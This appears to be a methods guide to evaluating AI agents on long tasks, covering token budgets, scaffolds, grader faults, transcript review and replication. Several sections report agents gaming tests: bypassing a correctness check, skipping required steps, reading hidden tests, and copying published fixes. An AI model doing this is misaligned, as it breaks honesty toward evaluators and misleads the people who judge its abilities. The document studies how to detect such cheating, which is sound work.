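|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
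| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on Terminal-Bench grew at a rate close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The total gain on Terminal-Bench seems very small, but its budget rose by only 37%. The FrontierMath figure is rough, since it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

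A budget curve can be drawn from runs at the largest budget alone. The transcript records how many tokens the agent had used when it first got the right answer, so a run with a 10-million-token limit also shows whether the agent would have succeeded within 1 million. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the tighter limit, which may not hold if it is told its budget.

The scoring rule inflates the curves. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its answers was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one, so a curve could never fall. When they counted only the first or last answer in the no-feedback condition, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

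Feedback also helped, but few users would have the same kind. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the agent learned whether each one was correct, but only 9.3 when it did not. Someone with a new problem has no answer key and has to rely on an imperfect check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that this limits the accuracy an agent can reach by retrying. Suppose an agent writes a correct program in 10% of attempts, and the tests accept every correct program but also 10% of the wrong ones. On average, 100 attempts then produce 10 correct programs and 9 wrong ones that pass. A program that passes is correct only 53% of the time, regardless of the number of attempts.

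### Deciding when the curve is flat

McFadyen and colleagues estimated how fast success, y, was still growing at the largest budget, B:

growth = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is the rise in success rate, in percentage points, per tenfold increase in tokens. In this analysis, a curve counts as flat if its growth is below 1 point. For example, if success rises from 58% to 60% when the budget doubles from 5 to 10 million tokens, growth is 2 / log10(2) ≈ 6.6 points, so the curve is still rising.

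Plots of score against token budget should use a logarithmic budget axis. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. On a linear axis, such a curve seems to level off because each further gain needs twice as many tokens as the last.

The rule also needs a lot of data. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one success adds 0.2 percentage points, and it takes two extra successes in the final doubling to change the curve from "flat" to "rising". With 12 tasks, a single late success is enough. This sensitivity may be why the curves for SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern across models. For one long task run ten times, the rule is practically useless, and testers have to read the transcripts to find out whether the agent was still making progress when it ran out of tokens.

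Researchers disagree about how soon performance plateaus as the token budget grows. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds a plateau for the models of every release period it examined, although the largest useful budget grew over time. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau up to 100 million tokens, with gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million. These results are compatible if the plateau on long attacks lies beyond 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of five models plateaued on the longer of AISI's simulated networks, which has 32 steps. One of the two, the oldest model tested, was apparently stuck after a few steps, while the other, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of them.

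A tester who cares about value for money can stop earlier. AISI describes a measure from the security company Irregular called cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that still fail. The budget at which it is lowest is a sensible limit for a business. A tester who wants to find the most an agent can do should set a higher limit, because the hardest tasks are often solved last. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

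### Budgets for long tasks

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared how long tasks take people with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve them, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. Longer tasks needed more tokens, roughly thousands for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. AISI describes tokens as proportional to human time, but these figures rise faster than that, so they are only orders of magnitude. Even so, a fixed token budget will run out on the longest tasks first. No model AISI tested completed its 20-hour network attack with a budget under 30 million tokens.

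A small token budget can shorten measured time horizons. For the best recent models on AISI's cyber tasks, the 80% horizon was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. Newer models made better use of extra tokens, so the growth trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The budget doesn't have this effect with every model and set of tasks. In METR's test of Claude Code, quadrupling the limit barely changed the horizon.

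Few benchmarks allow enough tokens for work that would take a person weeks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, is an exception. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original, read its documentation and check its version against some of the tests, but not the hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so Epoch considers them nearly perfect, though they miss the benchmark's pass mark of 100%. Gotree's public code may also have been in the model's training data.

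According to Epoch AI, many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task, which would have stopped this run long before the end. The Epoch AI leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, with three attempts at each of 30 tasks. If every attempt cost as much as gotree, testing one model would cost about $22,600. A single run of one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600, so a seven-day limit would have cut it off. The MirrorCode paper set no time limit and a different token budget, so its scores are not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

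### The computer that the agent runs on

Testers often overlook how much memory and processing power the agent's virtual computer has. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. At the strictest level, a task's virtual computer was shut down if it exceeded the recommended amount even briefly. The most generous level had no limit, and its success rate was 6 percentage points higher than the strictest level's.

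Two effects produced this gain. With three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change significantly, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4 points, because the agent could now use methods that needed a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large collection of standard software and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less. A strict limit therefore favours models that use few resources over those that rely on heavy tools, which do better when the limit is generous.

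If most crashed runs would have failed anyway, METR's option of counting spurious failures as successes overstates the agent's ability, and its option of rerunning them is better.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the baseline memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched the resources used. Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models.

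Infrastructure difficulties can also remove tasks from a test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that, because of them, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. The 23 missing problems could change a score by up to 4.6 percentage points.

None of these experiments included runs that last for days, where crashes are likely to matter more. If a virtual computer had a 1% chance of crashing each hour, a one-hour run would finish 99% of the time and a hundred-hour run only 37% of the time.

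### Better models and the elicitation gap

The **elicitation gap** is the difference between what a model achieves in a particular test and what it could achieve with better elicitation. It might shrink as models improve, since a capable model should need less help from its scaffold. Starace tested this with five models on GAIA, using 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each.

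He compared three scaffolds. ReAct is the simple loop of action and result. Planner-actor-rater uses one copy of the model to plan, another to act and a third to judge the answer. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The table shows success rates on the harder level, excluding attempts affected by a software fault between the scaffolds and Anthropic's service.

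| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap in points | Gap between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 4 |

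On the easier questions, the gap shrank as expected for stronger Claude models, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder ones, Opus had the largest gap of all, plausibly because a scaffold makes the most difference on tasks that a model can do only with help. Opus answered most of the easier questions in any scaffold but had room to improve on the harder ones. As models improve, testers give them harder tasks, which can widen the gap again.

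However, ReAct had no text editor and a different web tool from the two planning scaffolds, so the 28-point gap includes the effect of the tools. A tester who had used only ReAct would still have badly underestimated Opus, but the gap is weak evidence that strong models depend on how a scaffold divides up the work. The planning scaffolds had identical tools, and the gap between them fell from 26 points for Haiku to 1 for Opus, much as Starace had originally predicted. Gemini's 11-point gap shows that this does not hold for all strong models. Private reasoning was also off throughout, which may have made written plans more valuable than they would be in normal use.

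### Two teams with opposite rankings

The same figures show how honest testers can disagree about which of two models is better. Suppose one team works mainly with Gemini. It tries all three scaffolds, finds that Gemini scores highest with planner-then-executor, and runs GPT-5.5 only in plain ReAct. Gemini wins by 86.0% to 76.4%. Another team does the reverse, choosing the best scaffold for GPT-5.5 and running Gemini in ReAct, and finds that GPT-5.5 wins by 82.2% to 69.4%.

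Giving both models equal effort would reveal the problem, but repeating the experiments would not, because each team could get the same ranking again. If both models get their best scaffold, Gemini leads by 3.8 points, which could easily be chance on 86 questions. If both run in ReAct, GPT-5.5 leads by 7 points. So even with equal effort, the ranking depends on whether the reader cares about tuned or untuned performance.

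Testers can put equal effort into each model by trying the same number of configurations, spending the same number of working hours and using the same development tasks. The settings don't have to be identical, since the same prompt may suit one model and not the other. Equal effort is hard even for careful testers. Starace notes that Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of their models and less on the rest.

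### What a failure shows

If an agent fails ten times out of ten, the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 31%. That interval applies only to the configuration tested, so it accounts for chance but not for a poor prompt, a missing tool or a budget that was too small. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could change a judgment about whether it is dangerous.

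Testers can never fully prove that an agent is unable to do a task, because they would have to rule out every configuration that someone might reasonably try. But some evidence makes a failure much more convincing as a sign of inability.

The transcripts should show that the agent failed at the task itself, not at an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, and that it had stopped making progress well before its budget ran out. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve new tasks.

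Testers should then try substantially different configurations, preferably with help from somebody who expects the model to succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored poorly in CORE-Agent but did better when Carlini, who knew Claude Code well, ran it in Claude Code. Ten small variations on one prompt would have been much less informative, because they would probably have shared the same weakness.

It also helps to show that the test itself works. If the same set-up succeeds on a shorter version of the task, the tools and the grader are probably sound. If a person or another agent has completed the full task in the same environment, the task is possible. Testers could also give the agent a hint about the step where it gets stuck. If it then finishes, it was missing one idea, but if it still fails, it probably has a broader weakness.

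## Checking that a reported success is real

An agent may pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. The grader may have accepted bad work, or the agent may have copied the answer. To check a success, testers need to inspect the output and the grader, review how the agent got its result, and ask someone who knows the field whether the work is good.

### Does the output meet the task?

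Testers should inspect what the agent produced and disregard its closing message. In the rainfall example, the task was to produce a database with a search page, but the grader queried the database directly, so the run could have passed even if the search page did not work. Testers could suspect this from the transcript if the agent never opened the page, or last opened it before a major change.

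Polished documents also need checking. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined a later CRUX evaluation in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. They looked up the paper's 46 references in three public registries, confirmed 20, found only a matching title for 8, and could not confirm the other 18. For a human-written paper on the same question, they could not confirm 4 of 69. A missing registry entry does not prove that the agent invented a reference, but somebody has to check those 18 by hand. A reference is most suspicious if it appears in a draft but not in any earlier search result or web page in the transcript.

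### Was the grader right?

A grader can accept work that it should reject. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer could write graphics-chip programs that ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary ones. The system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised and said it had strengthened its checks and was revising its paper and results.

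Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes similar problems in a benchmark for the same kind of program. Some generated programs did no work, and others contained the requested code but never used it. The lab therefore advises checking whether a claimed speed-up makes sense. The warning sign in a transcript is a sudden, implausibly large improvement after a small change.

Graders also reject good work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The researchers looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Two language models then judged whether the rejected answers deserved to pass, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine contradicted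 the policy the agent had to follow, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

When the 25 faulty tasks, half of the total, were excluded, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that the agents averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the faults had hidden about half of the agents' ability. That may be too strong, because nobody tested the agents on repaired versions of these tasks, and some might have been hard anyway. There is good evidence that the faults are real, since another team had independently found many of them.

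When a run is wrongly rejected, the agent has often given a sensible answer that breaks a rule it had no way of knowing. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a CORE-Bench question about the colour of a line, which accepted "blue" but not "light blue". The HAL team had to regrade CORE-Bench by hand because of faults like this.

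### Did the agent take a forbidden shortcut?

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, to get a better result. Many researchers call this reward hacking. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warns that the problem is especially serious for agents because they can often run code or use the internet.

A shortcut may show up in a transcript only as a missing step. The instructions for one CORE-Bench task were to run three scripts in order and report two labels from the resulting chart. An agent running GPT-5.4 found the labels in the text of the third script and answered without running any of the scripts. In its recorded reasoning, it acknowledged the instruction to run them and considered going straight to the last one. The answer was correct, so a grader that checked only the answer could not have caught the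 shortcut.

Testers should then count how many shortcuts led to a pass. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if nearly all the shortcuts occurred in failed runs, they did little to inflate the score.

In METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating changed the result enormously. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. Some runs obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

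| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A simplified example shows how the same runs can produce all three values. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard the four runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR's curve, rearranged, gives the horizon as:

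h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With t = 16 hours and β = 1, the horizon is about 7, 16 or 37 hours.

The real values lie much further apart because METR has few long tasks, and those tasks largely determine a strong model's horizon. Discarding the runs with cheating left several of the long tasks with no data, so the curve had to extend beyond most of the remaining evidence, and the interval reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success removed many of the failures that would have shown the limit of the model's ability, and the estimate went far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure.

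METR does not consider any of the three values robust. Each depends on a guess about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success overestimates the model if the shortcut was easier than the work. Discarding the runs also overestimates the model if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, because this removes the runs most likely to have failed. All three calculations count undetected cheating as honest success, so the true value could be lower than even 11.3 hours. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

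METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would provide better evidence, though a capable model may find new loopholes.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will perform elsewhere, and a success that relies on a quirk of the test may disappear when the setting changes. Some people object that any success should count, and that finding a clever way around a problem is itself a sign of ability. Shortcuts should also be excluded when measuring time horizons. The human times come from people who did the work, so comparing them with an agent that avoided it is meaningless.

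### Could the agent have looked up the answer?

Looking up an answer is easiest to detect when the agent does it during the run, because the transcript contains a web search or a visit to a later version of the code, followed by output that closely matches a published solution. Mohl and colleagues found runs on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had read the project's later history and copied the human fix. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found answers to security challenges on blogs and others that opened the benchmark's data online.

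Answers that a model learned in training are harder to detect because the agent has no need to search. The sign is a correct, specific detail that the agent could not have gotten from anything earlier in the transcript. In one security test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that it apparently remembered from public information about the software. Mohl and colleagues' human grader and both automated checks rated this as only a potential violation, because a human expert might legitimately have known the key too.

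Disconnecting the agent from the internet does not remove what the model has memorised. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions have appeared in training data. New tasks are a better defence. For example, the CRUX paper-writing task was based on a finished but unpublished paper, so there was no public version to find or memorise.

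### Would an expert accept the work?

An honest run can pass a sound test and still produce work that nobody would use. In August 2025, METR tested this with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple scaffold without showing it the tests, and excluded runs in which it had found the human solution online.

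The agent's changes passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and judged that none could have been merged into the projects' official code without substantial extra work. Each of the 15 had at least three of five kinds of fault: incorrect core behaviour, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors, and other problems with code quality. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each change.

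Eleven of the 15 unacceptable changes had also failed the maintainers' tests, so "none of 15" is less damning than it sounds. Only four changes had passed, and since none of those was acceptable, the exact 95% interval for the acceptance rate runs from 0% to 60%. METR's own staff reviewed the changes, and both projects have unusually high standards. But all four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and METR estimated that they needed 26 minutes of repair on average, which someone looking only at the test results would have missed.

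A larger study by METR (2026), published in March, avoided several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, covering 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The reviewers were not told whether a person or a model had written each change.

METR also gave the reviewers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence of bad work. To adjust for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

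After this adjustment, acceptance rates still averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some reviewers may have recognised the human changes, which would make the models look worse by comparison. Reasons for rejection included poor style, damage to other code, and failure to fix the original problem, so the tests had missed real errors as well as untidy work.

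The March study found "about half" where the August study found "none", but the two results are not directly comparable. The human solutions in the March sample averaged about 17 changed lines, compared with more than 500 in the August study. The March reviewers were also asked to ignore missing tests, the one fault that all four passing changes in the August study shared. Larger changes might still do much worse if judged by the full standard.

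METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their changes after a reviewer comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when it included only the models that were the best at their release.

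A transcript of such a run can look normal. The agent finds the fault, fixes it, sees its checks pass and stops. The signs of trouble are omissions, such as not writing tests or not updating the documentation.

### Reviewing transcripts

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for reviewing large numbers of transcripts. Reviewers decide what they want to know, organise the transcripts, read some of them, and turn the question into specific signs to look for. They then build an automated scanner, test it against human judgments, and use the results. The scanner can be a word search or a language model with detailed instructions.

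The sample of runs that people read should include passes and failures, short and long runs, and runs that stopped at a limit. Dubois and colleagues also recommend looking for successes with suspiciously few steps, and for agents that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Either pattern can indicate that the agent took a shortcut.

Random sampling can show that a problem is uncommon. If a share v of transcripts contains the problem, and a reviewer detects it in a share s of those, the chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is (1 − sv)^n. If the problem affects 5% of transcripts, a person who detects 80% of cases has to read about 75 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A scanner that detects half of cases has to process about 120. Mohl and colleagues arrive at the same numbers.

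Reviewing a random sample works poorly for a single long run, where one action can decide the result. The C compiler project had nearly 2,000 sessions. If a decisive shortcut had occurred in just one of them, a random sample of 120 sessions would have had only a 6% chance of including it. Reviewers of long runs therefore need scanners that cover the whole transcript and direct them to the important parts.

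A scanner's accuracy depends heavily on what it is meant to detect. Dubois and colleagues built one to detect when a model refused a task. A word search for phrases such as "sorry" missed many refusals, but a language-model scanner matched the human labels almost perfectly on 400 samples. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so this result is only weak evidence of how well scanners detect cheating.

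Mohl and colleagues tested scanners on four harder problems, using 742 human reviews. The table shows the share of real problems each scanner found, then the share of sound transcripts it wrongly flagged.

| Problem | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to answers | 70%, 16% | 42%, 5% |
| Answers that are easy to guess | 93%, 14% | 44%, 6% |
| Broken tools | 74%, 11% | 17%, 8% |
| Unclear answer format | 25%, 3% | 45%, 11% |

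Flagging every transcript that either scanner marked as suspicious raised the detection rate for access to answers to 75%, but only a little over a third of those flags were correct. Many false alarms came from missing context. In a security benchmark, for example, the scanners flagged almost every run because looking for restricted information was part of the task. The true detection rates could be lower, because the human reviewers may have missed problems themselves and could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced their judgments.

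Two language models checking a run for cheating can agree and both be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them and used two language models to judge whether the agents had cheated. The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. In a human check that deliberately focused on difficult cases, the judges agreed with each other on 23 cases, but the human label contradicted them on five of those. The error rate is probably lower on ordinary cases.

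Transect, software by Pilditch and colleagues, helps people navigate a single long transcript. It places the agent's activities, token use, messages from people and work by subagents on one timeline, and links each item to the original text. In the CRUX paper-writing run, which generated 13 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs by type of research activity, and labelled only two as forming hypotheses. A reviewer might conclude that the agent produced few new ideas, and can follow the links to the relevant passages to check.

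The scanner gave each output only one main label, so it could have missed ideas that came up during other work. It labelled every output five times, and all five labels matched for 82% of them. This measures consistency, but matching labels could still be wrong, and Pilditch and colleagues did not compare them with human ones. The same model produced the outputs and labelled them, and Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own output.

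One objection to automated review is that it uses one unreliable model to check another. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a specified behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a long task, and that reading existing runs costs less than making new ones. The scanner tests partly support this argument. Scanners found real faults that people would probably have missed, but made too many errors for testers to rely on them without also reading the transcripts themselves.

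People also have to read some passages the scanner did not flag, to estimate how much it misses. Human monitors can miss problems too, as they did with the invented phone number in CRUX #1. Some faults, such as an error in scoring code that runs after the agent has finished, do not appear in the transcript, so testers also have to examine the grader.

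## Repeating a long run

Testers can confirm that a success was real by inspecting the output, the grader and the transcript, but this does not show whether the agent would succeed again. A second run of a long task may cost as much as the first, so testers usually begin with cheaper kinds of repetition. The table lists them roughly from least to most demanding.

| Repetition | What it can show | What it leaves open |
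|---|---|---|
| Regrade the output | Whether the score depends on the grader | What the agent would do next time |
| Re-analyse the transcript | Shortcuts, human help and misread results | What the agent would do next time |
| Restart from a saved point | Which stage of the run decided the outcome | The success rate from the beginning |
| Rerun the same set-up | How often this agent succeeds at this task | Other tasks and scaffolds |
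| Change the scaffold | Whether success depends on one scaffold | Which part of the scaffold matters |
| Change the task instance | Whether success extends to similar tasks | The success rate on any one of them |
| Hand the claim to another team | Whether success depends on the original team | Why the results differ, if they do |

### From a new grade to a new team

Regrading can change a result a great deal. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) regraded stored outputs from several benchmarks, changing only the rule that turns outputs into a score. Scores moved by up to 20.9 percentage points, and on τ-bench two graders ranked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in opposite orders. The researchers also inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models, and none reported how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped alongside the main score.

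Full transcripts also let people ask questions the original testers did not consider. Masters and colleagues re-examined the records of GAP, a test of whether agents use tools safely, and found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe included forbidden tool calls. If the testers have thrown the records away, such a check requires paying for the runs again.

Researchers use "replicability" for different checks. Kapoor and colleagues use it for outsiders checking a team's claims against its published logs. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), who study social science, use it for applying similar methods to new data. They use "reproducibility" for three checks on the original data: rerunning the authors' code, rebuilding the analysis from the paper, and trying other reasonable analyses.

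Restarting from a saved point requires a copy of the virtual computer, the message history and the agent's notes. In the rainfall example, testers could save all three after ten hours, just before the agent needed the new web address. They could then continue the run five times with the hint and five times without it, at about half the cost of full runs, to find out whether the hint was decisive. But restarts can overstate reliability. Suppose an agent reaches a workable design in half of its runs and finishes the job in 90% of those. Ten restarts from a workable design would succeed about nine times, although only 45% of complete runs succeed.

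Complete reruns agree closely on some tasks and differ widely on others. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 short desktop tasks, which took about 90 seconds each on average. Scores were identical across all five runs on 48 of the tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) used a more open-ended task, in which an agent could run up to 40 experiments to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six scaffold-model pairings 52 times and scored each finished program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

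When the researchers retrained a finished program from scratch, its score changed by only about 0.0002. When they reran the agent, scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which was about fifty times as large and also exceeded the 0.0095 spread between the six pairings' averages. If they had compared two pairings using three runs each, the weaker one would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

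Running an agent on altered versions of a task tests whether its success depended on the details of the original. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes rewriting a project's code in ways that leave its behaviour unchanged, then running an agent on the variants. The procedure also repeats runs on the original code, because testers could otherwise mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the rewriting.

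Even a correct answer to one task may be of limited help with a related one. In *Unsatz*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked agents to discover the equations behind simulated systems, then set fresh agents to work on a second system that shared a mechanism with the first. Agents that started with a correct model of the first system solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts (36%), compared with 5 of 64 (8%) for agents without one.

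### What testers cannot hold fixed

A rerun need not produce the same transcript. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an agent for research problems, warns that rerunning a session will produce different proposals. Random sampling is part of what a rerun measures, so it is not an obstacle, but changes in the conditions between runs are a more serious problem.

| Change | Does it prevent an exact rerun? | What testers can still do |
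|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | No | Run the agent several times |
| Retirement of the model | Yes, unless someone can still run a copy | Test a successor and report it as a new claim |
| Hidden updates or provider settings | Perhaps, but testers may be unable to tell | Alternate the set-ups they are comparing |
| Changes to live websites | Yes, if the task depends on what changed | Use saved pages, or repeat the task on the current site |
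| Publication of a solution | Yes, if the agent can find it or the model has learned it | Set a new task of the same kind |

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the scaffold versions, model names, prompts and budgets, but not the service that supplied the models. The provider chose which build of a model answered each request, and they had no record of the choice. They point out that no team using a hosted model can hold the service constant. Jarmak therefore asks testers to fix the model version or state that the provider does not offer a fixed one.

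If a team tests one scaffold on Monday and another on Tuesday, a model update overnight will look like a difference between the scaffolds. Alternating between them on both days spreads the update's effect across both, although the results still won't match those of a team that tests a month later.

A team can avoid hidden model updates by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers. It also has to keep a copy of the software environment, because rebuilding the environment from the same instructions can produce different contents. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend recording the environment's digest, a fingerprint calculated from its exact contents, because a version label can later point to a different environment.

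A newer model could not repeat the C compiler project exactly, because it may have trained on the released compiler code. Writing a compiler for a different language would be a better test, and could show whether a new agent can do the same kind of work.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a replication

A replication of an existence claim succeeds if another team gets at least one success within a stated number of attempts. The team has to use the original pass mark, with no larger budget and no more human help than the original run had. It should also check the output for the faults that testers look for in any success.

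A repeated run can reach a similar result without the agent following the same path. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports three fresh runs in which a team of agents tried to improve the training of a small language model. The final scores differed by less than 0.2%, although the agents had explored different ideas.

A failed rerun does not refute the claim that an agent completed a task once. Even ten failures may not, since an agent with a 10% success rate will fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. To refute the claim, a critic has to regrade or re-analyze the original run and show that the success was not what the testers reported, for example because the grader was broken or a person supplied the solution.

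Repeated failures can still make an existence claim less believable. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a reported success was genuine and a 20% chance that it depended on unreported help, without which the agent always fails. If a genuine success would mean that the agent succeeds in 30% of runs, ten failed reruns should lower the reader's 80% to about 10%. If it would mean a success rate of 5%, the same ten failures should lower it only to about 71%. A team that claims a rare success therefore loses little credibility when others fail to repeat it.

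Before testing a claimed success rate, the replicating team should choose the lowest rate at which the claim would still matter, then work out how many successes would support it. Suppose a company reports an 80% success rate, and a customer needs the agent to succeed more than half the time. The customer could run the agent 20 times and require at least 15 successes. An agent with a 50% success rate would reach that number only 2% of the time, while an agent with an 80% rate would reach it 80% of the time. Five or fewer successes would be equally strong evidence that the rate is below 50%, and 6 to 14 would be inconclusive.

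Overlap between the old and new confidence intervals is not a sufficient test of replication. Small samples have wide intervals, so a team could make passing this test more likely by doing fewer runs.

### Spending $10,000

A team with $10,000 can afford ten runs at $1,000 each. The best way to divide them depends on the claim.

| Design | Claim it serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of one task | This agent succeeds at this task at a certain rate | It says almost nothing about other tasks |
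| Two runs on each of five tasks | This agent can do this kind of work | It gives very rough rates for individual tasks |
| Five runs in each of two scaffolds | The result does not depend on one scaffold | It can detect only enormous differences |

Running one task ten times suits a business that wants to use the agent for exactly that task. Even then, five successes would give a confidence interval of 19% to 81% for the success rate. It would take at least nine successes to support a rate above 50%, and an agent with a true rate of 80% would get that many only 38% of the time.

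Two runs on each of five tasks support a claim about a kind of work better than ten runs of one task. Suppose an agent has a 90% success rate on half of the tasks of that kind and 10% on the other half, so its average is 50%. Ten runs of one randomly chosen task would estimate that average with a standard error of 41 percentage points, because the task could be an easy one or a hard one. Spreading the runs over five randomly chosen tasks cuts the standard error to 20 points.

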